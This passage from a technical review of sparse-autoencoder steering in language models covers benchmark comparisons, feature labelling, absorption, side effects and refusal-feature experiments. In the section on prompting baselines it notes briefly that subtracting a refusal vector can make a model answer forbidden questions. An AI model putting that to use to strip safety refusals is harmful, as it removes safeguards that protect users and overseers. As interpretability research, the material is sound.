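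1. For each post, compute the share of tokens on which a feature is active, and treat the feature as detecting the tag if the share exceeds a threshold.
2. Score the match with an adjusted F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which allows fair comparisons between common and rare tags.
3. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts, and drop features that score very low on a separate test of their effect on the output.
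4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

They then clamped these features in Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32. For several forums, the overall scores were about as high as the LoRA score from AXBENCH. On the concept rating alone, the features came close to prompting. As a control, they steered with 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels, and these did about as badly as in AXBENCH. The improvement therefore came from the choice of features and labels, not from another change in the set-up. The new labels explain only part of the improvement, because the chosen features also did better than random ones when both groups kept their Neuronpedia labels.

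This is good evidence that AXBENCH understates what the best SAE features can do, but it doesn't show that SAEs match LoRA. The LoRA score came from AXBENCH's concepts, while the SAE scores came from 50 pairs picked because the match was good. The only other method Jørgensen and Hansen ran on the same concepts was prompting, which still scored higher overall. Picking pairs this way may also explain why a similar attempt by Wu and colleagues failed. Jørgensen and Hansen could leave out any concept for which the SAE had no good feature, whereas Wu and colleagues kept every concept on the list and used their 144 examples to find the SAE feature that detected it best. Their average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Detecting a concept may also take different features from producing it.

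Two of their other criticisms carry less weight. They write that AXBENCH used the same strength for every feature, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept. They also found answers that the judge had marked wrongly. For example, a feature for "training" made the model draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", and the judge gave the answer 0 for the concept. But in three of the four examples they print, another rating was also 0, so a fairer judge would have given the same overall score. A small trial with Danish students suggested that people rate some aspects more generously than the judge, but it found no clear bias for or against particular methods.

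### When the label fits and steering still fails

Some of the features Ronge and colleagues tried worked well. One for regret and mourning made the model continue "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a sad story, and one for lists turned a description of photosynthesis into a list. Others had plausible labels but unexpected effects. The unsteered model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. At a coefficient of 1, the layer's only tennis feature changed the answer to soccer, and the model mentioned tennis only at 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee at 5. At 6 and 8 the model first named hot tea, and at 8 its grammar also began to get worse. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at every strength they report.

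It's hard to know how much any one of these examples shows, because each setting has only one continuation, sampled with some randomness and a fixed seed. A slight change in the probabilities can change which word the model picks, so soccer may have appeared by chance rather than as an intermediate step toward tennis. The robin, which stayed the same at three strengths, is harder to explain that way. Ronge and colleagues don't claim to know how common such failures are, but they argue that anyone who wants to use steering for safety should worry if a few are this easy to find.

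The failures may also depend on the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B well with the Llama Scope SAEs either, although the same procedure worked on Gemma. The difference could come from the model or the SAEs, so a good result on Gemma may not carry over to other models.

### Is prompting a fair comparison?

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes steering less useful in a product but still useful in research.

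Whether the comparison is fair depends on what steering is for. If you want a chatbot to talk about baseball, prompting is the obvious alternative, and AXBENCH gives you no reason to use an SAE. But a successful prompt doesn't show whether a particular feature represents baseball inside the model, because a prompt can work without anyone knowing which activations it changes. Steering with the feature tests a specific claim about those activations, and the test can succeed even if steering scores lower than prompting.

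But this defence only covers prompting. The difference in means and ReFT-r1 also steer by adding a vector to the activations, and both did better than the SAE features in AXBENCH. Anyone who argues that an SAE has found the model's own representation of a concept needs to explain why a vector from 144 examples often produces the concept more reliably. Bad labels are one explanation, and the results on Stack Exchange tags partly support it.

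Prompting also compares less well with steering when the model has been trained not to do what the prompt requests. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) gives refusal as an example. Finding a prompt that gets a model to answer a forbidden question can be difficult, while subtracting a vector for refusal is more direct. AXBENCH tests concepts that a model will readily write about when told to, so it favours prompting more than a benchmark of behaviours that training discourages would.

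### Supervised vectors for 512 concepts

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues extracted supervised vectors for 512 concepts in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025; published in *Science* in February 2026). The concepts fall into five classes: fears, moods, personas, experts in academic fields, and people who love a particular place.

To get a vector for the fear of marriage, the researchers take several hundred general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and ask the model what it thinks of them. Half of the prompts begin with an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. At each layer, they record the activation $h$ at one token near the end of the prompt and train a non-linear predictor $f(h)$ of whether the instruction was there. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of

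$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_k)\,\nabla f(h_k)^\top,$$

which is the direction along which the predictor's output changes most, on average over the $n$ examples. Steering then adds a multiple of each layer's vector at every token, in nearly all the layers. This is a much broader intervention than the single layer in AXBENCH.

Beaglehole and colleagues report that newer and larger models were more steerable, that the vectors carried over between human languages, and that several could be combined. They also report that steering could improve a model's capabilities beyond what prompting achieved. In AXBENCH, by contrast, the scores for SAE features and the difference in means hardly changed between the 2B and 9B models, and only prompting improved by much. But AXBENCH covers only two sizes of one model family and uses different concepts for each layer, so it is a poor test of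 whether larger models are more steerable.

A follow-up by Davarmanesh and colleagues, which shares an author with the *Science* paper, found that steering success depends heavily on which token's activation is used to extract the vectors. The original method used the token that closes the header of the assistant's turn. On Llama-3.1-8B, this steered 99% of the moods but only about 10% of the fears, and 49.3% of the concepts on average. Using the token that opens the header instead raised the figure for fears to 74.5% but lowered the figure for moods to 72.5%.

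Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore chose the token separately for each layer, picking the one that attended most to the added instruction, which raised the average to 78.2%. They then replaced the yes-or-no training labels with the amount of attention, reasoning that an instruction to fear snakes matters more for a question about fears than for one about the colour of the sky. The complete method steered about 95% of the concepts. The model already contained hundreds of concepts that had looked impossible to steer, but the earlier extraction had missed them.

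Likewise, a failure to steer with an SAE feature doesn't show that the model has no usable direction for the concept. But these percentages can't be used to compare SAEs with other methods, because none of the five extraction methods that Davarmanesh and colleagues compared was an SAE. The percentages also give the share of concepts that the experimenters judged successfully steered, which is a different measure from AXBENCH's score.

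### Combining features

More recent SAE methods often steer with several features at once. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better steering from combining features with similar representations. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, eight features were hardly better than one, so the benefit probably depends on the features chosen and their weights.

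*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) chooses its features by comparing two sets of texts, one with the target behaviour and one without. For each feature $j$, the method computes

$$\Delta_j = \bar{a}_j^{+} - \bar{a}_j^{-},$$

where $\bar{a}_j^{+}$ and $\bar{a}_j^{-}$ are the feature's average activations in the two sets. It then builds a steering vector from the decoder vectors of the features with the largest differences. The paper's expectation is that a few selected features will bring in fewer unrelated attributes than an ordinary difference in means.

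The two approaches are closely related. Suppose you kept every feature and weighted its decoder vector by $\Delta_j$. The base vector $b$ would cancel, and the sum would be

$$\sum_j \Delta_j d_j = \bar{\hat{x}}^{+} - \bar{\hat{x}}^{-},$$

the difference between the average reconstructions. That is the difference in means without the part that the SAE's reconstruction error holds. Keeping only the top features removes more of it, which helps if the discarded part is noise and hurts if it carries some of the concept. Either way, the method needs examples with and without the behaviour, so it gives up the SAE's independence from labelled data.

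In late 2026, prompting still works better than steering for getting a model to write about an ordinary topic. ReFT-r1, which learns both to detect a concept and to produce it, has by far the best score of the single vectors in AXBENCH. SAE features do poorly when chosen by their automatic labels and considerably better when selected carefully, but neither Wu and colleagues nor Jørgensen and Hansen compared carefully selected features with ReFT-r1 on the same concepts. Unlike supervised methods, SAEs provide a list of candidate features without anyone having to name the concepts in advance.

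## Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

Steering with a feature works only if writing the feature into an activation changes the output to match the feature's description. A feature labelled "hair", for example, should make the model write about hair. This can fail because descriptions nearly always come from the texts on which a feature is active, and a feature can be active on a word without making the model output that word.

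### Input scores and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which change what the model writes in a way people can understand. They score every feature on both roles.

Both scores need a list of the tokens that the feature's decoder vector $d$ favours. The list comes from the logit lens, a shortcut that treats $d$ as if it were the activation after the last layer, skipping every layer between the SAE and the output. The logit lens normalizes $d$ and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which converts final activations into logits. The 20 tokens with the highest logits form the list.

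For the input score, they take 20 to 100 sentences on which the feature is strongly active and pick the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the share of these tokens that are on the list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|},$$

where $T$ is the set of top-activating tokens and $L$ is the list.

The output score comes from an intervention:

1. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".
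2. Run it again with the feature's activation raised by ten times the largest activation that any feature has on the prompt.
3. In each run, find the most probable token on the list. Let $p$ be its probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, and compute $P = (1 - r/|V|)\,p$.
4. Subtract the first run's $P$ from the second run's.

In practice, the rank hardly affects the output score. A token with probability 0.01 must be among the top 100, and in Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens that makes the factor in brackets more than 0.999. The score is therefore almost exactly the rise in the probability of one listed token. On a neutral prompt that probability starts near zero, so the second run alone is usually enough. It takes about six seconds per feature.

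A feature at layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model shows how far apart the scores can be. It was most active on tokens such as "_primary" (the underscore stands for a space), and the list from its decoder vector also consisted of versions of "primary". Its input score was 0.82 and its output score 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered with it on the prompt "She saw a", a medium strength gave a sentence about a teacher, and a high strength gave "school school school". The model continued as if the previous word had been "primary". (They count the teacher as no effect, though it may not be a coincidence.)

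A feature at layer 22 had the opposite profile, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its list consisted of variants of "hair". At a well-chosen steering strength, the model wrote about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess", and at a high strength it repeated "hair".

Few features have both high input and high output scores, and those that do are less useful than their output scores suggest. One had "contact" at the top of its word list but made the model repeat "lenses", a word further down the list. Another had "missions" at the top but produced "statement". These features get high output scores because the list happens to include a word that often follows the top one.

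### Where output features are, and what selecting them gains

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both.

The low scores in the middle layers are hard to interpret because the logit lens skips the layers that follow. A feature that changes the topic through several more layers may promote words that aren't on its list, and it would then score near zero even if it steers well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet.

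To test whether the output score predicts steering, they generated 50 texts per feature and counted the listed tokens in each. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text across all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Keeping random subsets of the same size made no significant difference. Choosing late layers does not fully explain the improvement, since features from those layers averaged only about 0.8 before selection by output score. The test is partly circular, however, because it counts the same 20 tokens whose probability the output score measures.

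AXBENCH is a better test because its judge checks the steered text for the concept named in the feature's label. On Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average AXBENCH score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (an 86% gain) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21%). Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their results with AXBENCH's published SAE scores, which were lower than their own scores without selection.

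They suggest that their baseline was higher because they sampled different instructions or because the judge was unstable. The order of averaging may also have raised it. They average each rating over a concept's five test answers before taking the harmonic mean, which never gives a lower score than AXBENCH's order. So they have not established that selected SAE features rival ReFT-r1. The gain over their own baseline is better evidence that selection helps, though the average for selected features excludes every concept whose feature failed the test.

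### Why the label misses the effect

An SAE feature is active where $e_j \cdot x + c_j$ is positive, so a label based on the texts that activate it describes the encoder vector $e_j$. Steering adds the decoder vector $d_j$. Written for all the logits at once, and leaving aside the final normalization, the gradient estimate of its effect is

$$\Delta \approx \alpha\, W_U\, J(x)\, d_j,$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix that describes how the final activation responds to small changes in $x$. The encoder vector doesn't appear in this formula at all. SAE training does link $e_j$ to $d_j$, but $J(x)$ comes from the later layers of the language model, which the standard SAE objective ignores.

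Another reason a feature for a word often fails to produce that word is that a language model predicts the next token, so it uses information about the current token mainly to work out what follows. After "primary", that is often "school". *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma-2-2B that was active on the names of months but made the model write the digits of years. The feature was active only on months that came after a day, as in "1st of January", where a year naturally follows. Another feature was active on "say" and made the model write text that activated a feature for "hello".

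Two features can have similar top texts and similar logit-lens tokens but different effects on the output. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two such features active, both related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features can write to several later layers.

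The two features connect to different later features. The one that mattered for the earlier prompt leads to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other leads to features for hexadecimal colour codes. On a prompt for the hex value of green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Its label was roughly right, but the feature affected a narrower set of outputs than the label suggested.

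Goel and colleagues then tested whether these connections help to predict steering. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 with the top-activating texts alone, 0.446 with the logit-lens tokens added, and 0.355 when the later features were also included. The top-activating texts, which people normally use to label features, were thus barely better than guessing, although the features in each group were chosen because they looked alike. The results are preliminary, the sample is small, and even the best score is far from 0.

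### One feature, many effects

Because $J(x)$ depends on the context, the same decoder vector can have different effects in different prompts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They removed one feature at a time from SAE reconstructions at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and recorded the change in every logit, relative to the reconstruction with the feature left in. Removing feature $j$ always moves the layer 12 activation in the direction $-d_j$, and only the distance varies. Any other variation in the result must come from later in the model.

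They then scaled each context's vector of logit changes to length 1 and averaged the cosines between all pairs. The average is 1 if removing the feature always pushes the logits in the same direction. It is close to 0 if the directions are unrelated, but also if half are the exact opposite of the other half, so they also tested for opposite pairs, separate clusters and directions that share a few dimensions.

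Hoang and colleagues call some of the features value-like because they contribute to facts the model has learned, such as the country a city is in. The others were active on nearly all prompts of a task that the model has to solve from the prompt itself, such as copying the word that followed an earlier sequence of random words or applying a rule about made-up categories. They call these pointer-like, after program variables that store the location of a value instead of the value. Translation, one of the prompt-based tasks, needs both learned facts and information from the prompt.

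The table adds up their results over three types of SAE. It includes only features with at least eight usable contexts and counts a prompt-based feature once for each task where it was found.

| Effect of removing the feature | City and country features | Prompt-based features |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 | 3 |
| One axis, but both signs | 14 | 0 |
| Several distinct directions | 12 | 0 |
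| A few shared dimensions | 2,032 | 3 |
| Many dimensions, or unresolved | 2,589 | 74 |
| No pattern fitted | 5,960 | 159 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

Only about one in 400 of the city and country features had a consistent direction, and about a fifth had effects confined to a few dimensions. Hoang and colleagues suggest that suppressing a feature for France might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in another.

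An inconsistent direction is not necessarily a failure in a prompt-based feature. A feature that helps the model copy a word should raise "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effects would look scattered even if it worked perfectly. Removing nine prompt-based features together from one SAE cut accuracy on a task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. A description such as "copies the word that came next" could be correct for a copying feature, but a fixed set of output words could not. Steering with such a feature would have to be judged by whether the model copies more or less.

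The results also help to explain why steering sometimes has the opposite of its intended effect. Complete reversals, where a feature pushes all the logits one way in some contexts and the opposite way in others, were rare, with only 14 cases. But a feature's effect on a single logit can change sign without a complete reversal. Suppose a feature changes two logits by $(2, 1)$ in one context and $(2, -1)$ in another. The cosine between these effects is 0.6, so they broadly agree, but steering toward the second token would work in the first context and make that token less likely in the second.

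Clamping can cause a reversal by itself. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) notes that clamping may suppress a feature where it is very active and amplify it where it is weak. Clamping to 5, for example, adds $3d$ to a token where the activation was 2 and subtracts $4d$ from one where it was 9. The paper therefore adds the same vector in every context and uses two measures of consistency. The first penalizes opposite effects, while the second only checks whether the effects lie on a single axis. A feature that scores well only on the second has a clear effect but an unreliable sign.

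Hoang and colleagues studied one layer of one small model and used at most 64 contexts per feature. They also removed features instead of amplifying them. Removing a feature changes the activation only by the feature's contribution, whereas steering usually changes it by much more. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the prompt stops mattering at very high steering strengths. The effects therefore become consistent, but by then the text has usually broken down.

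### Building a vector for its measured effect

One remedy is to stop assuming that the decoder vector produces what the encoder vector detects, and to look for a vector that does. Chalnev and colleagues did this in 2024 with a method they call SAE-targeted steering. They first measured what a steering vector does to the model's writing. They generated texts with and without steering, fed both sets back through the unsteered model, and computed

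$$y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[f(x)],$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of SAE feature activations. Each entry of $y$ is the amount by which steering raised one feature in the resulting text. This was how they found that the month feature produces years.

They repeated the measurement for 50,000 steering vectors $v$, taken from the decoder of a larger SAE, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the effects, $\hat{y} = vM + b$. The predicted effect on feature $j$ is $v \cdot M_j + b_j$, where $M_j$ is column $j$ of the matrix. Among vectors of a given length, the one that points along $M_j$ should therefore raise feature $j$ the most. The final vector is

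$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert},$$

rescaled to length 1. The constant $b$ holds the effects that the formula predicts regardless of the vector, and $Mb$ is the direction that adds most to them. Subtracting it is meant to remove changes that have nothing to do with the target.

The new method uses the SAE's encoder for measurement and gives the target feature's own decoder vector no special role. Chalnev and colleagues tested it on nine topics with the prompt "I think", and scored the output by multiplying a rating for the topic by a rating for coherence. At its best strength, the new method averaged 0.37, against 0.13 for the feature's decoder vector and 0.12 for a difference in means. It clearly lost only on writing in French, to the difference in means. The largest gain was for London, from less than 0.01 with either of the other methods to 0.58. At very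 high strengths, though, the London vector produced text only about fashion shows and art exhibitions in the city. The method also requires the SAE to have a feature for the topic.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by researchers at Anthropic in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, which uses derivatives instead of generated text to find vectors that promote single tokens. The method averages $J(x)$ over a thousand prompts and over the current and later token positions, then multiplies $W_U$ by this average to get one vector per vocabulary entry. To first order, adding the vector for "rugby" raises the average logit of "rugby" more than adding any other vector of the same length. The logit lens is the special case that treats the average as the identity matrix, so the Jacobian lens corrects for the layers that Arad and colleagues' token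 lists skip.

The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, and it chose soccer. When they swapped the activation's components along the soccer and rugby vectors, it answered "Rugby". The vectors also changed the model's inferences. The model normally answered 8 when completing a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6, although neither animal's name appeared in the prompt or the answer.

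They also tested how much of an ordinary concept vector has this kind of effect. For each concept, they took the model's activation after a request to talk about it and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts, much as in a difference in means. They split the result into a part made from 16 of the new vectors and a remainder, and scaled both to the same size. The first part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping concepts along it put the target among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. So most of a vector that identifies a concept may do little to make the model name it.

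A model can also express a concept without naming it. When the prompt contained a Spanish passage, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" made the model say that the passage was in French, and name Victor Hugo when asked for an author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A vector built to make the model say "French" would therefore be a poor choice for making it write French, and a steering result for one of these tasks may not hold for the other.

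### Labelling a feature by what it makes the model say

Another remedy is to keep the vector and change the label. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, do this for models that describe images. They give the model a blank white image, add an SAE feature's decoder vector at every position in the image encoder, ask the model what it sees, and use the answer as the feature's label.

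They compared these steering-based labels with labels based on the five images that activated each feature most. For one feature, the image-based label was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the steering-based label described intertwining branches with berries. The images included birds because birds sit on branches. In InternVL3-14B, they examined 300 features on which the two methods differed most. Image-based labels named an animal instead of the background in 125 cases, even when the prompt highlighted the active parts of each image with a heatmap. Hiding everything but the active parts reduced this to 19.

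On most measures, labels from steering alone did worse than image-based ones. One test generated new images from each label and measured how well the feature's activation distinguished them from random images, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the model Gemma 3, steering labels scored 0.675 and image-based labels scored 0.723 or 0.791, depending on how the images were presented. Labels made by steering while showing the model the top-activating images did best, scoring 0.788 or 0.838. But all of these tests measure how well a label predicts what activates the feature, not whether it predicts what steering will do, which is the main advantage one would expect from a label made by intervention.

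Image-based labels also scored better when they resembled the steering label for the same feature. Comparing the two labels is therefore an easy check, and in a text model it would have revealed that the month feature makes the model write years.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) compute the steering vector from a description. They train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. To steer, they edit the description, rebuild activations from the original and edited versions, and add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations.

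In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested a plan to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, edited related words, and steered at the line break. With strong enough steering, this worked about half the time, sometimes with odd results such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the vector may simply have promoted that word.

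A second experiment is harder to explain that way. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and steered the model at that token. Odd answers became much more common than when they steered with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The descriptions often contain false details about the text the model has read, so a successful edit is evidence only for the part of the description that it changed.

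## Side effects: when changing one feature changes others

A feature can produce the right concept and still be hard to use, because changing it changes other things too. Someone who turns up a refusal feature wants the model to refuse dangerous requests without getting worse at arithmetic. So a decomposition also needs features that you can change one at a time without changing the rest. SAE features overlap, so they meet this requirement only approximately at best, and less well the harder you steer.

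### How one feature leaks into another

If you steer with feature $i$ by adding $\alpha d_i$ to the activation, the sum that decides whether another feature $j$ is active becomes

$$e_j \cdot (x + \alpha d_i) + c_j = (e_j \cdot x + c_j) + \alpha\, e_j \cdot d_i.$$

Steering feature $i$ changes the reading of feature $j$ by $\alpha$ times the overlap $e_j \cdot d_i$. Suppose the overlap is 0.3, the constant $c_j$ is −1, and the token has nothing to do with feature $j$, so that $e_j \cdot x = 0$. Before steering, the sum $e_j \cdot x + c_j$ is −1, and the ReLU turns it into 0. Steering with $\alpha = 10$ raises the sum to $-1 + 10 \times 0.3 = 2$, so feature $j$ becomes active with a value of 2.

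At a strength of 3, the sum would be −0.1 and the feature would stay off. The constant keeps it off until the strength passes $1/0.3$, or about 3.3. Training set the constants to suit ordinary activations, and steering often pushes activations well beyond that range. Negative overlaps lower the sum and can switch off a feature that the text would otherwise activate. Clamping a feature can cause the same side effects.

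The SAE's readings are only a stand-in for what matters, which is how the later layers respond. Evan Duan, in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, writes the same estimate for a feature further along in the model. If $\phi_j(x)$ is the activation of that later feature, then for small changes

$$\Delta \phi_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla \phi_j(x) \cdot d_i.$$

For later features, each feature's gradient replaces its encoder vector. A steering vector that overlaps slightly with many of these gradients will slightly change many of those features.

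### A refusal feature that made a model worse at maths

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) measured the harm such a disturbance can do. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, to refuse more dangerous requests without retraining. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after layer 6, then asked the model for a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each of these candidates to a value of 12 and kept the one that most reliably increased refusals on a sample of 250 other prompts.

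The table shows how often the model refused unsafe and safe prompts from Wild Guard, and its accuracy on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Setting | Refuses unsafe | Refuses safe | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| System prompt about safety | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |

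You'd expect steering with a refusal feature to cause some extra refusals of safe prompts, but the drop in maths is more surprising. Refusals don't explain it, because O'Brien and colleagues found none in the steered model's benchmark answers. The model got more questions wrong, and on MMLU it picked answer C much more often than any other.

Raising the steering strength from 10 to 12 increased the drop in MMLU score from about 10 points to about 33. Theory predicts that the damage from weak steering grows with the square of the strength, which would have meant an increase of only 44%. The useful strengths for this feature were already well outside the range of weak steering.

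Refusal might have been a special case, since safety training could have tied it to many other behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried a feature that made the model write about Western philosophy. Steering with this feature could lower the scores even more, and one answer included the false claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards refusal also lowered its MMLU accuracy, from 68.0% to 59.1%.

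They don't claim to know the mechanism. Interference between features would produce losses like these, but so would pushing the activation further than the model ever does by itself. Steering with a random vector of the same length would help separate the two explanations. They suggest avoiding some of the losses by steering only when a separate classifier flags the prompt, and they tried this in a first experiment. They also suggest that a larger SAE might have more precise features.

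### When a feature covers only part of its concept

Enlarging the dictionary can split features as well as make them cleaner. A feature for mathematics, for example, may split into features for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied this using the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, it found two features for the letter L, one active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that start with a capital "L".

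They detected splits by training a classifier on the single most useful SAE feature, then on the best two, and so on, counting a split whenever one more feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Splitting matters little to someone who only wants to understand the model, since both halves are easy to recognise. But subtracting one of the two features to remove "starts with L" leaves the other in place. The five coffee features that Ronge and colleagues found in one layer of Llama may be a similar case.

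Absorption is harder to notice. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The word "short" always starts with S, so its activation contains $p + s$. Consider two possible dictionaries:

- With decoder vectors $p$ and $s$, both features must be active on "short", and the sparsity penalty $\sum_j a_j \lVert d_j \rVert$ is 2.
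- With decoder vectors $p$ and $p + s$, only the second feature needs to be active. Its vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about 1.41.

Both dictionaries rebuild the activation exactly, and both cost the same on every other word with an S at the front. Training therefore prefers the dictionary in which the "short" feature has absorbed "starts with S". The general feature must then stay off on "short", which it does if its encoder vector is $p - s$. (The trick works only because "short" never occurs without its S.)

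Chanin and colleagues first produced this in a toy setting with four perpendicular features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but it merged two of them, as in the second dictionary, when one occurred only alongside the other.

The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2-2B. A feature at layer 3 was active on most tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction from a linear probe, about a fifth of the S feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it added about as much of that direction as the S feature normally does. Turning off the "short" feature affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than turning off any other feature did. When the probe direction was removed from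 the "short" feature first, turning it off had no significant effect.

This affects steering in two ways. First, turning off "starts with S" has no effect on the word "short", where the feature is already off, so the concept remains in every word that has absorbed it. Second, adding the "short" feature also adds "starts with S". The interference formula doesn't capture this second effect. In the example, the overlap between the general feature's encoder vector and the vector we add is $(p - s) \cdot (p + s) = 0$, so the SAE shows no change in the general feature even though the activation has gained a full unit of $p$. Anyone who checks for side effects with the same SAE they steer with could therefore miss them.

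Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They counted only cases where the main features were completely off and one other feature clearly took over, so the true rate is probably higher. Choosing a different size or sparsity doesn't remove the problem. (Whether any dictionary is the right one is a further question.)

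### Predicting which features will be hard to steer

Steering every feature at many strengths to see what happens is slow. Two attempts from 2026 use statistics that are available before steering.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) predict how strongly a feature must be added to steer a model. They picked features that were active more often on harmful requests than on neutral text and dropped those without a measurable effect on the output. They then added each remaining feature's decoder vector at eight strengths between 0.25 and 20. A feature's required strength was the lowest one that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by ten percentage points. They compared this strength with how crowded the feature's neighbourhood was, measured as the mean cosine similarity between its decoder vector and the 50 nearest ones.

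Crowded features tended to need less steering strength. The strongest rank correlation was −0.546, for 73 features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Squaring −0.546 gives 0.30, so crowding accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in the order. The correlation was only −0.188 and −0.220 at two layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and it was too weak to distinguish from zero at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, close to the output.

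They also combined crowding with two other measures to separate easy features, which needed a strength of 3 or less, from hard ones. The probability that this prediction ranked a randomly chosen easy feature above a randomly chosen hard one (the AUROC) ranged from 0.610 to 0.822 across conditions. Guessing would give 0.5.

This is enough to decide which features to try first, but not to choose the strength. A regression to predict the strength explained almost none of the variation, partly because the tested strengths were so coarse. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 87 of the 88 features that worked needed a strength of 2, 3 or 5. Still, crowding was a better predictor than a quick experiment. With a wider SAE at the same layer, its correlation was −0.435, compared with −0.339 for the change in refusals after steering once at a strength of 1.

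Khan and colleagues suggest that crowding makes features easier to steer because of the same overlap that causes interference. Adding a feature's vector also raises its neighbours, and if those neighbours also promote refusal, the total effect is larger. In the strongest condition, the neighbours of easy-to-steer features were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features. Khan and colleagues measured only refusals, so they can't say whether steering crowded features also does more damage.

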